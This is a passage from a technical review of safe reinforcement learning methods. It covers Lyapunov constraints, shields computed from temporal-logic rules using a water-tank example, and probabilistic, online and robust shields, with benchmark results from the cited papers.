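### How much the Lyapunov constraint contributes

Later researchers changed the constraint and tested how much it helps. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija and colleagues added a second estimate, of the constraint cost the agent has probably incurred on its way to the current state. They require past and future cost together to stay within d0. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, presents this as a way to avoid the excessive computation of the Lyapunov approach, but that computation comes largely from the linear program for the slack, which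 the constant slack already avoids.

Satija and colleagues also correct actions with a projection, but they measure the slope at the proposed action instead of the baseline. In the corridor example, the slope at the baseline is zero, so a layer that uses it would not correct the turn. The slope at a full turn is 4, so with the same limit of 0.05, their layer would reduce the turn from 1 to about 0.51. The expected cost would still be about ten times the limit.

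The most informative test comes from Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*. They rebuilt DDPG with action projection, because the original code was unavailable, and ran it on 12 Safety Gym tasks in which robots move to goals or push boxes among hazards. They also tried a deliberately crude method that uses only the recovery rule. It optimises only the reward when the current policy is within the budget, and only the constraint cost when the policy is over budget. All the safe methods started from the same initial policy, trained to minimise the constraint cost.

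The table averages their results over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. In the other four tasks, which used a four-legged robot, none of the safe methods produced a policy that did the task well.

| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final return, relative to plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
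| Lyapunov action projection | 49% | 30% |
| Recovery rule alone | 68% | 45% |
| Sikchi and colleagues' method | 6% | 38% |

Almost half of the policies produced by action projection were over budget, only slightly fewer than with the Lagrangian method. The 2019 learning curves were smooth by contrast, but the tasks were different, each result came from only three seeds, and a reimplemented algorithm may perform worse than the original. Still, Sikchi and colleagues also found a practical problem that any implementation would face. Each corrected policy uses the previous policy as its baseline, so the agent has to store every policy since the start of training. Training a new network to imitate the corrected policy avoids this, but imitation errors led to frequent violations.

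Sikchi and colleagues conclude that CPO and action projection owe their safety mostly to the recovery rule. In the first 400 updates, both used it often, in many cases about as often as the crude method did. But in their table for the harder box-pushing task, the recovery rule alone produced unsafe policies 77% of the time with the point robot and 79% with the car, compared with 36% and 23% for action projection. So projection itself seems to prevent some violations, though it also lowered the average return.

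Their own method keeps the Lyapunov condition but enforces it with a penalty instead of a projection. If an update raises the expected constraint cost at a state by ΔQ, the penalty is

−β log(ε − ΔQ),

which grows without limit as ΔQ approaches the slack ε. The algorithm uses only the slope of this penalty at the current policy, where ΔQ is zero, and that slope is β/ε. The penalty therefore acts like a Lagrangian price on risk that depends on the unused budget. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the price is 0.1 when the unused budget is 5, and 10 when it is 0.05. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this price rises before the agent goes over budget.

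This also leaves a margin for estimation errors. In a small test problem, as the agent estimated Q_D from fewer samples, violations rose quickly with CPO and action projection but much less with the penalty. The method still depends on a safe start. On one of the 12 tasks, Sikchi and colleagues could not find a policy within the budget even by training on the constraint cost alone, and 34% of their method's policies on that task were unsafe.

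## Shields built from a temporal logic rule

The Lyapunov methods and Dalal and colleagues' safety layer rely on estimates from data, so they need experience before they can protect an agent well. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed computing a complete shield before learning starts, using a written rule and an abstraction, a simplified model that allows every behaviour the real environment can show. The shield blocks unsafe actions from the agent's first step, however bad the agent's policy is. Here the safety function labels each action safe or unsafe, and the label can depend on earlier events as well as the current state.

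The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, the agent decides whether the inlet valve is open or closed. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and the designer does not know how its energy use depends on the water level. The agent therefore has to learn which levels use little energy, while the shield handles the flows and limits, which the designer does know.

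### The tank's rule

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and the tank's rule uses two of them. G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step", so XX means "two steps from now". The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The rule has four parts, which must all hold.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows |
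| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | A valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | A valve that has just opened stays open for two more seconds |

A list of forbidden water levels could not express the last two parts of the rule. At 50 litres, closing the valve is fine if it has been open for a minute but breaks the rule if it opened a second ago. Software therefore translates the rule into an automaton, a state machine that takes the level and valve setting as input at each step and keeps track of only the history the rule depends on. The tank's automaton has six normal states: the valve has been open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, or closed for one, two, or three or more. If the rule is broken, the automaton moves to an error state.

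This works for safety rules, which are rules whose every breach shows up after a finite number of steps. "The level reaches 60 litres eventually" is instead a liveness property. However long the level has stayed below 60, it could still get there later, so no single moment counts as the breach. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shield can still keep such a goal within reach. For example, it can stop a delivery drone from draining its battery on the way. Whether the drone then arrives depends on the agent, which must at least keep exploring.

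### The tank as a game

The abstraction of the tank divides the water into 100 levels of one litre each and lists how the level can change in one second. With the valve open, the water can stay at its level or rise by up to two levels. With the valve closed, it can stay or fall by one. The abstraction contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater. It can be coarse, as long as it includes every change in level that the real tank can make, because a shield built without one of them could be unsafe. Including changes that the real tank can't make results in a shield that is stricter than necessary.

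Combining the six automaton states with the 100 levels gives 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues add an error state for when the rule is broken and a "paradise" state for when the tank does something the abstraction rules out, which brings the total to 602.

The calculation then treats the tank as a game between two players. Each second, the controller opens or closes the valve, and an opponent picks any change of level that the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the rule holds for ever. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the opponent does. It corresponds to the safe set from the first section, but it covers the worst case that the abstraction allows. A computer finds it by elimination:

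1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as losing.
2. Mark a state as losing if every action available there could lead to a losing state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it finds no more losing states.

The states that remain are the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues note that the time needed to compute it grows linearly with the size of the game.

The tank example is small enough to work through by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues' automaton leaves a margin of one litre at each end, so levels below 1 litre or above 99 litres count as breaches. The table shows which other states the elimination removes.

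| Valve | Permitted settings next | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | Open | 97–99 litres | 95–97 litres |
| Open for 2 seconds | Open | 97–99 litres | None |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Either | None | None |
| Closed for 1 second | Closed | 1–2 litres | 2–3 litres |
| Closed for 2 seconds | Closed | 1–2 litres | None |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | Either | None | None |

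Round 1, for example, removes 97.5 litres with a valve that opened a second ago, because the valve has to stay open and the level could rise to 99.5. Round 2 removes 95.5 litres with the valve in the same state, because the level could rise to 97.5, a state that round 1 already removed. A third round removes nothing, because every remaining state has at least one safe valve setting. In total, the elimination removes nine combinations of valve state and one-litre level in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

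The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region. Suppose the valve has been closed for a while. If the agent opens it at 93.5 litres, the level could be 95.5 litres after one second with the valve open, which is a losing state. Opening it at 92.5 litres leads to at most 94.5 litres, which is still in the winning region. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. If the agent closes an open valve at 3.5 litres, the level could be 2.5 litres after one second with the valve closed, which is also a losing state. Closing it at 4.5 litres is safe, so the shield blocks closing the valve below 4 litres.

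Once opened, the valve stays open for at least three seconds, and the tank can gain up to 2 litres per second, so the highest safe level for opening it is 99 − 6 = 93 litres. Once closed, it stays closed for at least as long, and the tank can lose up to 1 litre per second, so the lowest safe level for closing it is 1 + 3 = 4 litres. The shield also forces the valve open when the level drops below 2 litres and forces it closed when the level rises above 97. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent can open or close the valve freely once three seconds have passed since the last switch.

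A one-step check, like Dalal and colleagues' layer, would let the agent open the valve at 96.5 litres, since the next level is at most 98.5. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow. The elimination detects such risks no matter how many steps ahead the overflow could occur.

The elimination also shows when a rule is impossible to keep. If the valve had to keep each setting for 60 seconds, a single opening could add 120 litres to a 100-litre tank, and never opening the valve could let the tank run dry. The elimination would then remove every state, and no shield would exist. In practice, Könighofer and colleagues say, the solution is to lower the safety requirements, if possible.

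### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learning agent. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In the 2018 conference version of the paper, they kept only the post-posed shield.

With a list of safe actions, the agent can pick the one it rates highest, but its learning algorithm must handle a set of available actions that changes from step to step. Könighofer and colleagues note that some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can do this, and that adding a list can be hard for algorithms without such a version. A correcting shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, but it may replace the agent's choice with a poor one. To reduce this problem, Alshiekh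 and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield carries out the first safe action in the ranking and picks one itself only if none of the ranked actions is safe.

With a correcting shield, the designer also has to decide what the agent learns about an action it proposed but did not carry out. Suppose the agent proposes closing the valve at 3 litres and the shield keeps it open. The designer can record a penalty for closing, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever running the tank dry. Alternatively, the designer can credit closing with the reward the agent received for keeping the valve open. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, but this does no harm while the shield corrects them.

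The shield must stay in place after training, with or without penalties. A policy trained without them may depend on being corrected. Penalties probably reduce the number of unsafe actions the agent proposes, but they don't guarantee that it proposes none. In their review, Könighofer and colleagues recommend that the agent attach the reward to the action the shield carried out, because otherwise corrections can disrupt what it learns about the effects of its actions.

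### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule. The agent starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action that leads only to other winning states. The shield allows only such actions, so the agent stays in the region forever and always has an allowed action. The proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a badly trained network or a random action cannot invalidate it. In Chow and colleagues' method, by contrast, errors in the learned networks can break the guarantee. The shield also needs no baseline policy or safety budget, and it prevents every breach instead of limiting the average number.

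They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in at least one environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a breach whatever the agent did afterwards. A more permissive shield would therefore be unsafe in some environment that it is supposed to cover.

However, "as little as possible" is relative to the abstraction. If the inflow were always 1 litre per second and the outflow always half a litre, opening the valve for three seconds would add only 1.5 litres. The agent could safely open the valve at up to 97.5 litres, but the shield would still stop it at 93. If the cheapest way to run the heater involved opening the valve at 95 litres, a shielded agent could never use it. A designer who measures the flows more precisely can build a shield that blocks fewer safe actions.

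The third result is that any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. This requires that the agent can observe the shield's internal state, which in the tank includes how long the valve has kept its setting. Otherwise, the agent would see the same action at the same level sometimes move the valve and sometimes not. If the shield picks replacement actions itself, it must also pick them the same way throughout training. The result does not cover how fast the agent learns, and deep learning algorithms often have no convergence guarantee even without a shield.

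All of this holds only if the real system stays within the abstraction. Suppose a technician installs a stronger pump that delivers up to 3 litres per second. If the agent opens the valve at 92.5 litres, the level can reach 95.5 after one second, which is impossible in the abstraction. The game then moves to the paradise state, which counts as a win for the controller because no controller can be expected to handle behaviour the designer ruled out. Every action is allowed once the game is won, so a shield built exactly as described would stop blocking actions after the tank first behaved unexpectedly.

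A real installation needs some other response. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either taking a predefined fallback action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest available action. They also point out that a shield can't check whether its inputs are correct. If a camera system fails to recognise an obstacle, the shield will let the robot drive into it.

### The 2017 and 2018 experiments

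Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small simulated tasks, and built all the shields on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The 2018 version of their paper replaces the Atari game Seaquest with a Pac-Man-style maze.

| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with walls and four bombs | Don't crash, and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds |
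| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Don't hit the walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Don't hit the walls | 2 seconds |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | Not given |
| Water tank | The rule above | Less than 1 second |
| Pac-Man-style maze | Don't run into the ghost | Less than 7 seconds |

They report no violations by a shielded agent in any task. In both grid worlds, where the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order, only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. On the 9 × 9 grid, the shielded agent also tended to learn faster. An unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, so it did worse than both the shielded agent and an unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty. This fits the earlier finding that the right penalty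 size is hard to choose.

On the 15 × 9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues compared four versions of the correcting shield. The agent ranked either one action or three, with or without a penalty for corrected actions. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. The others were just as safe but settled on longer routes. Ranking three actions helped partly because each time the agent proposed something unsafe, it updated its estimates for up to four actions, compared with two when it named only one. The published curves cover just 100 episodes, so the other versions might have found the best path later, as the convergence result suggests.

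The car moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. This is enough because the car's turning circle has a radius of about 23 pixels, so a car heading straight for a wall has plenty of room to turn if it starts 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which improved but was still crashing at the end of training.

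In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and sees only the screen. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It prevented all violations but did not change how well the agent learned. In the maze, the shielded agent cleared the game from the first episode. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

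Preventing crashes often speeds up learning, as it did with Dalal and colleagues' spaceship. Könighofer and colleagues warn that it can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. In their test, an agent steered a delivery drone through a grid of buildings while a second drone flew nearby. They built the shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held however it behaved. The shielded agent had no collisions in five training runs. It learned in a fraction of the time taken by the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward after many collisions.

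These results show that shields work as proved when the model is correct. The experiments didn't cover incorrect models, because the grid-world shields used exact models of the grids. On a real machine, the hard part is writing an abstraction that leaves nothing out, and none of these experiments measured how hard that is.

### How the game grows

The number of states in the game is the number of automaton states times the number of abstraction states. If the valve had to keep each setting for 30 seconds instead of three, the automaton would need 60 states instead of six, and the game would have about 6,000 states. Measuring the level in tenths of a litre instead of whole litres would multiply that by ten. A computer can handle either change easily.

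Adding components that affect each other takes much more computation. Suppose several tanks share a supply pipe that can feed only one valve at a time. The game must then track all the tanks together, and each tank multiplies its size by 600. Two tanks give 360,000 combinations, three give 216 million and four give about 130 billion. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more.

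The game does not have to include everything the agent observes. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the computation needed to build a shield depends only on the rule and the parts of the environment that matter for it. The tank's shield does not model the heater, so the heater can be arbitrarily complicated. A shield may therefore be feasible for a task that is much too complex to solve by the same methods.

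Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, still consider this approach too demanding, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions and people must put considerable effort into the rule and the model. They propose that the designer instead list unsafe actions directly, along with actions that cannot be part of an optimal solution. This requires no model or advance computation, though they analyse only deterministic environments. For the tank, however, the designer would have to work out unaided the thresholds of 93 and 4, which the game computes. They say the list can be incomplete because the agent can generalise from it and from failed episodes, but an agent that has to learn about a missing entry from a failed episode has already taken the unsafe action.

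A shield can also be too large for people to understand. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this with decision trees that show which actions a shield allows in a situation and why it blocks the others. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, and building them requires no information beyond what the shield uses.

Dividing a continuous space into cells enlarges the game further and can make a shield stricter than the real system requires. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents shields that work directly on continuous states and actions. Its method checks that the shield can find a safe action in every state. In a finite game, the elimination procedure ensures this automatically. The check also covers rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on moving in circles.

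### Shields for rules that change

A shield built in advance enforces a fixed rule, but a robot moving through an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles that it must avoid. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that sees one unit of distance in each direction. Their coarsest grid divides its field of view into 20 × 20 = 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Building a new one from scratch at every step is possible but slow.

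Before the robot sets off, their method builds one shield for each cell, which enforces only the rule "avoid this cell". While the robot moves, the software combines the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example if it must turn left to avoid one obstacle and right to avoid another. The software therefore rules out such positions and any action that could lead to them, and repeats this for any position that then has no allowed action, as in the water tank example. This takes less time than building a new shield from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

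The robot also has to move safely from one shield to the next, since it can't see beyond its field of view. Corsi and colleagues put an imaginary fence around the visible area, so every shield keeps the robot inside it. If the next shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one until a later shield does. They prove that with this method the robot never collides and always has a safe action, as long as the obstacles do not move.

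Preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. In 70 random navigation problems, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than building a new one. That is still too slow for some uses, as the robot in their model makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Corsi and colleagues also report that the robot sometimes got stuck, where it stayed safe but could not finish its task.

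*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) deals with environments that break the designer's assumptions. It uses GR(1) rules, which have the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the system must keep these guarantees". These rules can express some liveness goals as well as safety rules. Software can compute a controller for a GR(1) rule in polynomial time, whereas the time for unrestricted temporal logic can grow double-exponentially.

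Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a pump in a mine. The shield must guarantee that the pump runs when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stays off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the behaviour of an ordinary shield is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues' system monitors the assumptions and pauses the agent when one fails. It then weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened and checks whether a controller can still keep all the guarantees. If none can, it weakens a guarantee too. It then builds a new shield from the revised rule, which people can read to see what the system changed.

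In tests on the mine pump and Seaquest, agents with the adaptive shield earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the rules. But full compliance is weaker evidence of safety here than with a fixed rule, because the system can relax a guarantee it cannot meet. In the mine, it has to give up some protection against either flooding or explosion. Most designers would want to make that choice themselves, in advance.

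### Tools that build shields

Nearly a decade after the first paper, shields are still uncommon in reinforcement learning research. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) blame this mainly on practical obstacles. Their own program, Tempest, can build shields for environments with random events and adversaries, and they know of no other tool that does so for random environments. But it ran from the command line, while most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python. Users had to describe the environment in PRISM, a specialised modelling language that few of them knew, then extract the table of safe actions from Tempest's output and connect it to their learning code.

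Pranger and Könighofer's new library, TempestPy, removes the first obstacle. The user supplies a model, a safety property and the largest acceptable risk, and the library builds the shield and attaches it to a standard learning environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the actions it chooses. If no action is within the acceptable risk, a shield that gives a list offers the least risky actions.

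To help with the modelling, they created Minigrid Safe, a collection of grid worlds with hazards such as slippery floors and hostile opponents. The software writes the PRISM model of each world automatically. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and its shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training. Both results are averages over five runs.

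The software derives the model from the simulated world, so the two always match. Minigrid Safe is therefore a good place to learn how shields work, but it avoids the main difficulty with a real machine, which is that someone has to write the model by hand and may leave something out. The current version of Tempest also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use more compact representations, and to generate models automatically for other simulators, including one for robots.

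## Shields for random environments, with known and estimated probabilities

The water tank's shield can rule out all risk because the agent always has a valve setting that is safe whatever the flows are. Many environments have no such action. Suppose a delivery robot works beside an open stairwell on a wet floor, where any move may make it slip sideways. A run of slips onto the stairs is unlikely, but the elimination procedure does not account for probability, so it may eliminate every position.

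A zero-risk shield can be too strict to be useful even where it leaves the agent some actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested one on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The shield allowed only 2% of a reward-seeking agent's actions, although that agent had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit without a shield.

A probabilistic shield accounts for the probability of each slip and blocks an action only if its risk is too high. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) proposed this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* for environments whose probabilities the designer knows or has estimated beforehand.

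### Risk thresholds

The safety function here is the lowest achievable probability of harm. Write r(x) for its value in state x and r(x, a) for its value after taking action a there:

r(x) = 1 if x is a forbidden state, and otherwise r(x) = min_a r(x, a),

where r(x, a) = Σ_x′ P(x′|x, a) r(x′).

The value r(x, a) assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after action a. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes it for every state and action. Jansen and colleagues look only a fixed number of steps ahead (the horizon), because over unlimited time the probability of an accident is often 1 whatever the agent does, and because errors in the model build up as the horizon grows.

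Suppose the robot is at a junction and can take one of three routes to the next junction, where the horizon ends. The hallway takes 12 steps and has a 1% risk of a fall. The landing takes 8 steps and has a 10% chance that the robot slips to the edge of the stairs, where even its safest manoeuvre fails 20% of the time, so the risk of a fall is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The route along the edge takes 4 steps and has a 10% risk.

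The shield can apply an absolute threshold, which allows every action with r(x, a) up to a fixed limit. Or it can apply a relative threshold, which allows an action if

δ × r(x, a) ≤ r(x),

for some δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

| Threshold | Routes allowed | Fastest allowed route |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | None | None |
| 1%, or δ = 1 | Hallway | 12 steps, 1% risk |
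| 5%, or δ = 0.5 | Hallway, landing | 8 steps, 2% risk |
| 10%, or δ = 0.1 | All three | 4 steps, 10% risk |

The two kinds of threshold behave differently when conditions change. If a spill makes every route six times as risky, the 5% limit blocks all three, and the shield needs a fallback, usually the safest action. The relative threshold with δ = 0.5 still allows the landing, whose risk is now 12%. If the hallway is dry and has no risk, the relative threshold blocks any route with a risk above zero, even one in a million. Heck and colleagues' benchmarks all had a risk-free policy, so the relative shield allowed no risky choices in them, whatever the value of δ.

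Jansen and colleagues tested a relative shield with a ten-step horizon on a version of Pac-Man. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes and left the dots that Pac-Man collects out of the safety model. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Building the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

In Pac-Man with one ghost in a small maze, the agent won 84% of its 300 training games with the shield and 4% without it. With two ghosts in a larger maze, it won 40% with the shield and 4% without it. With four ghosts in the largest maze, neither agent won a game, though the shielded one scored higher. Ten steps of lookahead are too few to stop several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. In a simulated warehouse, 16% of episodes succeeded without a shield, and 71% succeeded with a shield covering the eight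 crossings nearest the exit, where the forklifts crowd together.

### How small risks add up

A threshold limits the risk of each decision, but not the risk of a whole episode. If the robot passes 50 junctions in a shift and takes the landing every time, its chance of a fall is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%, even though each choice is well within a 5% limit. If it always takes the hallway, the chance is still 39%, and the shift takes 600 steps instead of 400.

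An example from Heck and colleagues shows that a longer horizon does not fully solve this problem. An agent passes through three stages, and the last has an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two stages, the agent can take a shortcut with a 10% risk or a slower route with none. The limit for the whole episode is 20%. One shortcut followed by safe behaviour gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so a shield with a 20% threshold allows the shortcut at the first stage. At the second stage it calculates 19% again and allows the second shortcut. Taking both gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The shield calculates the risk each time as if the agent will act safely from then on, and leaves out the risk the agent has already taken.

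A shield with a memory could block the second shortcut after the first. But Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind, which uses only past events and the agent's current choice, can always both guarantee a risk limit and never interfere with a safe policy. Suppose chance sends the agent to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and one that certainly causes harm, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both causes harm every time. If the agent is in room 1 and proposes the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. Allowing the action in both rooms is unsafe, and blocking it in either room interferes with a safe policy. Alshiekh and colleagues could prove both properties for their shields only because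 those shields allow no risk.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that guarantee the agent stays within the limit and cannot allow any further policy without breaking it. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through choices that the agent made or proposed in earlier episodes and allows each one if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit is still within the limit. The order matters, because allowing a useless risk early can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one.

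In a power-management task with a 1% limit on the chance of harm, the unshielded agent had a 47.9% chance. A shield with a threshold for each state blocked nothing and left this unchanged. The new shield reduced it to 1.0% and allowed 79% of the agent's actions, compared with 77% for a zero-risk shield. The gain in allowed actions was larger on the slippery grid, where the new shield allowed 20% at a limit of 10%, ten times as many as the zero-risk shield. These guarantees hold only if the probabilities are known exactly.

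### Computing the risks during operation

A shield built in advance has to cover every situation the agent could meet, including many it never will. Online shielding computes risks only for situations that are about to arise. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* presented the method in 2020, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments.

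The method suits agents that make decisions only occasionally, such as a robot that chooses a direction at each crossing. While the robot drives along a corridor, the software works out which situations the robot could face at the next crossing, given everything other moving agents might do in the meantime. It then builds a small model that extends a fixed number of steps beyond the crossing and computes the risk of each exit. If another agent makes a decision before the robot arrives, the software can update the result.

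Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or make the other crash. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every calculation they timed took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. The method has no guaranteed maximum time, so the agent needs a safe way to wait.

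With a 15-step horizon, a simple learning agent lost no training games to collisions. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent that had trained and played without a shield won 54.

In another experiment, they trained neural-network agents to play aggressively and then tested each with and without a shield. In some training runs, the agent also received a penalty for every action the shield blocked. The table gives the number of wins in 1,000 games.

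| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% limit, plus penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% limit, plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

The agents that trained with a shield earned more reward during training but performed worst once it was removed. Penalties only partly reduced this problem. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less easily from a penalty for an action that might lead to a crash several moves later than from the crash itself. An engineer who plans to remove the shield after training should therefore expect more accidents than if the agent had trained without it.

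### Estimated probabilities

All these shields need the model's probabilities, and a designer usually has only estimates. Suppose an action led to harm in 3 of 100 trials and the limit is 5%. The estimate of 3% is within the limit, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. A shield that uses the estimate allows the action, and so does an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of the interval. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action. If the action had led to harm in 30 of 1,000 trials, the interval would be about 2.0% to 4.3%, and all three shields would allow it.

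A model contains many probabilities, and a shield is reliable only if every interval that matters contains the true value. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee gives a minimum probability that they all do. For 95% overall confidence in a model with 1,000 possible transitions, the designer can allow each interval a 0.005% chance of missing the true value. This makes the intervals considerably wider than in the example.

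*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) applies this to an agent that learns only from a fixed set of records, without acting during training. The method builds the intervals from the records and lets the agent consider only actions that pass the worst-case test. In most experiments the shield prevented unsafe policies, and it also improved performance, especially when data were scarce. However, the shield does not account for past risk, so small risks can still add up.

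### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) deals with uncertain probabilities and accumulated risk together. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic and sets p, the largest acceptable probability of breaking it. The shield must keep to this limit for every set of probabilities within the intervals.

It does so by giving the agent a violation budget, which starts at p. When the agent chooses how to act, it also divides its current budget y among the states that might come next. If v_a(x′) is the budget it assigns to state x′ after action a, the choice must satisfy

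Σ_a π(a|x) max_P Σ_x′ P(x′|x, a) v_a(x′) ≤ y,

where the maximum is over all probabilities P within the intervals. The budget for each next state must be at least the worst-case risk that remains there even if the agent acts as safely as possible. Once the agent has broken the rule, that risk is 1. The expected budget can never rise, so the probability of breaking the rule stays at or below p. This resembles the Lyapunov condition of Chow and colleagues, with the budget in the place of L. The difference is that the budget depends on the agent's route, so it can be high or low in the same state.

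In the three-stage example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. The first shortcut has a 10% chance of harm, and harm requires a budget of 1, so the budget v for the second stage must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.2, which means v is at most 0.111. Taking the second shortcut for certain requires 0.19, so the shield allows the agent to take it only with a probability of up to 12%. If the agent takes the slow route at the first stage, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second shortcut for certain.

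Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that the agent always has an allowed choice and every policy that follows the shield stays within the limit. They also prove that it is optimal. For every safe policy, the shield allows one with at least as high an expected return, apart from a loss that disappears if the software computes the worst-case risks exactly. If the designer has simplified the states, the optimality result also requires each history in the simplified model to match only one history in the real system.

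This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' impossibility result, because the agent now gives the shield more information. The agent has to assign its 50% budget across the two rooms before it knows which one it will enter. It can give room 1 a budget of 1 and room 2 a budget of 0, or the reverse, so the shield can allow either safe policy without allowing their unsafe combination.

The software used in the experiments allows less of this freedom because it raises the budgets of all possible next states by the same amount. In the two-room example, each room gets a budget of 0.5, so the agent may take the harmful action half the time in either. If that action gives a reward of 10 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, the agent can get an average reward of 2.75, whereas the best safe policy gets 5. The constant slack in the Lyapunov method has the same weakness.

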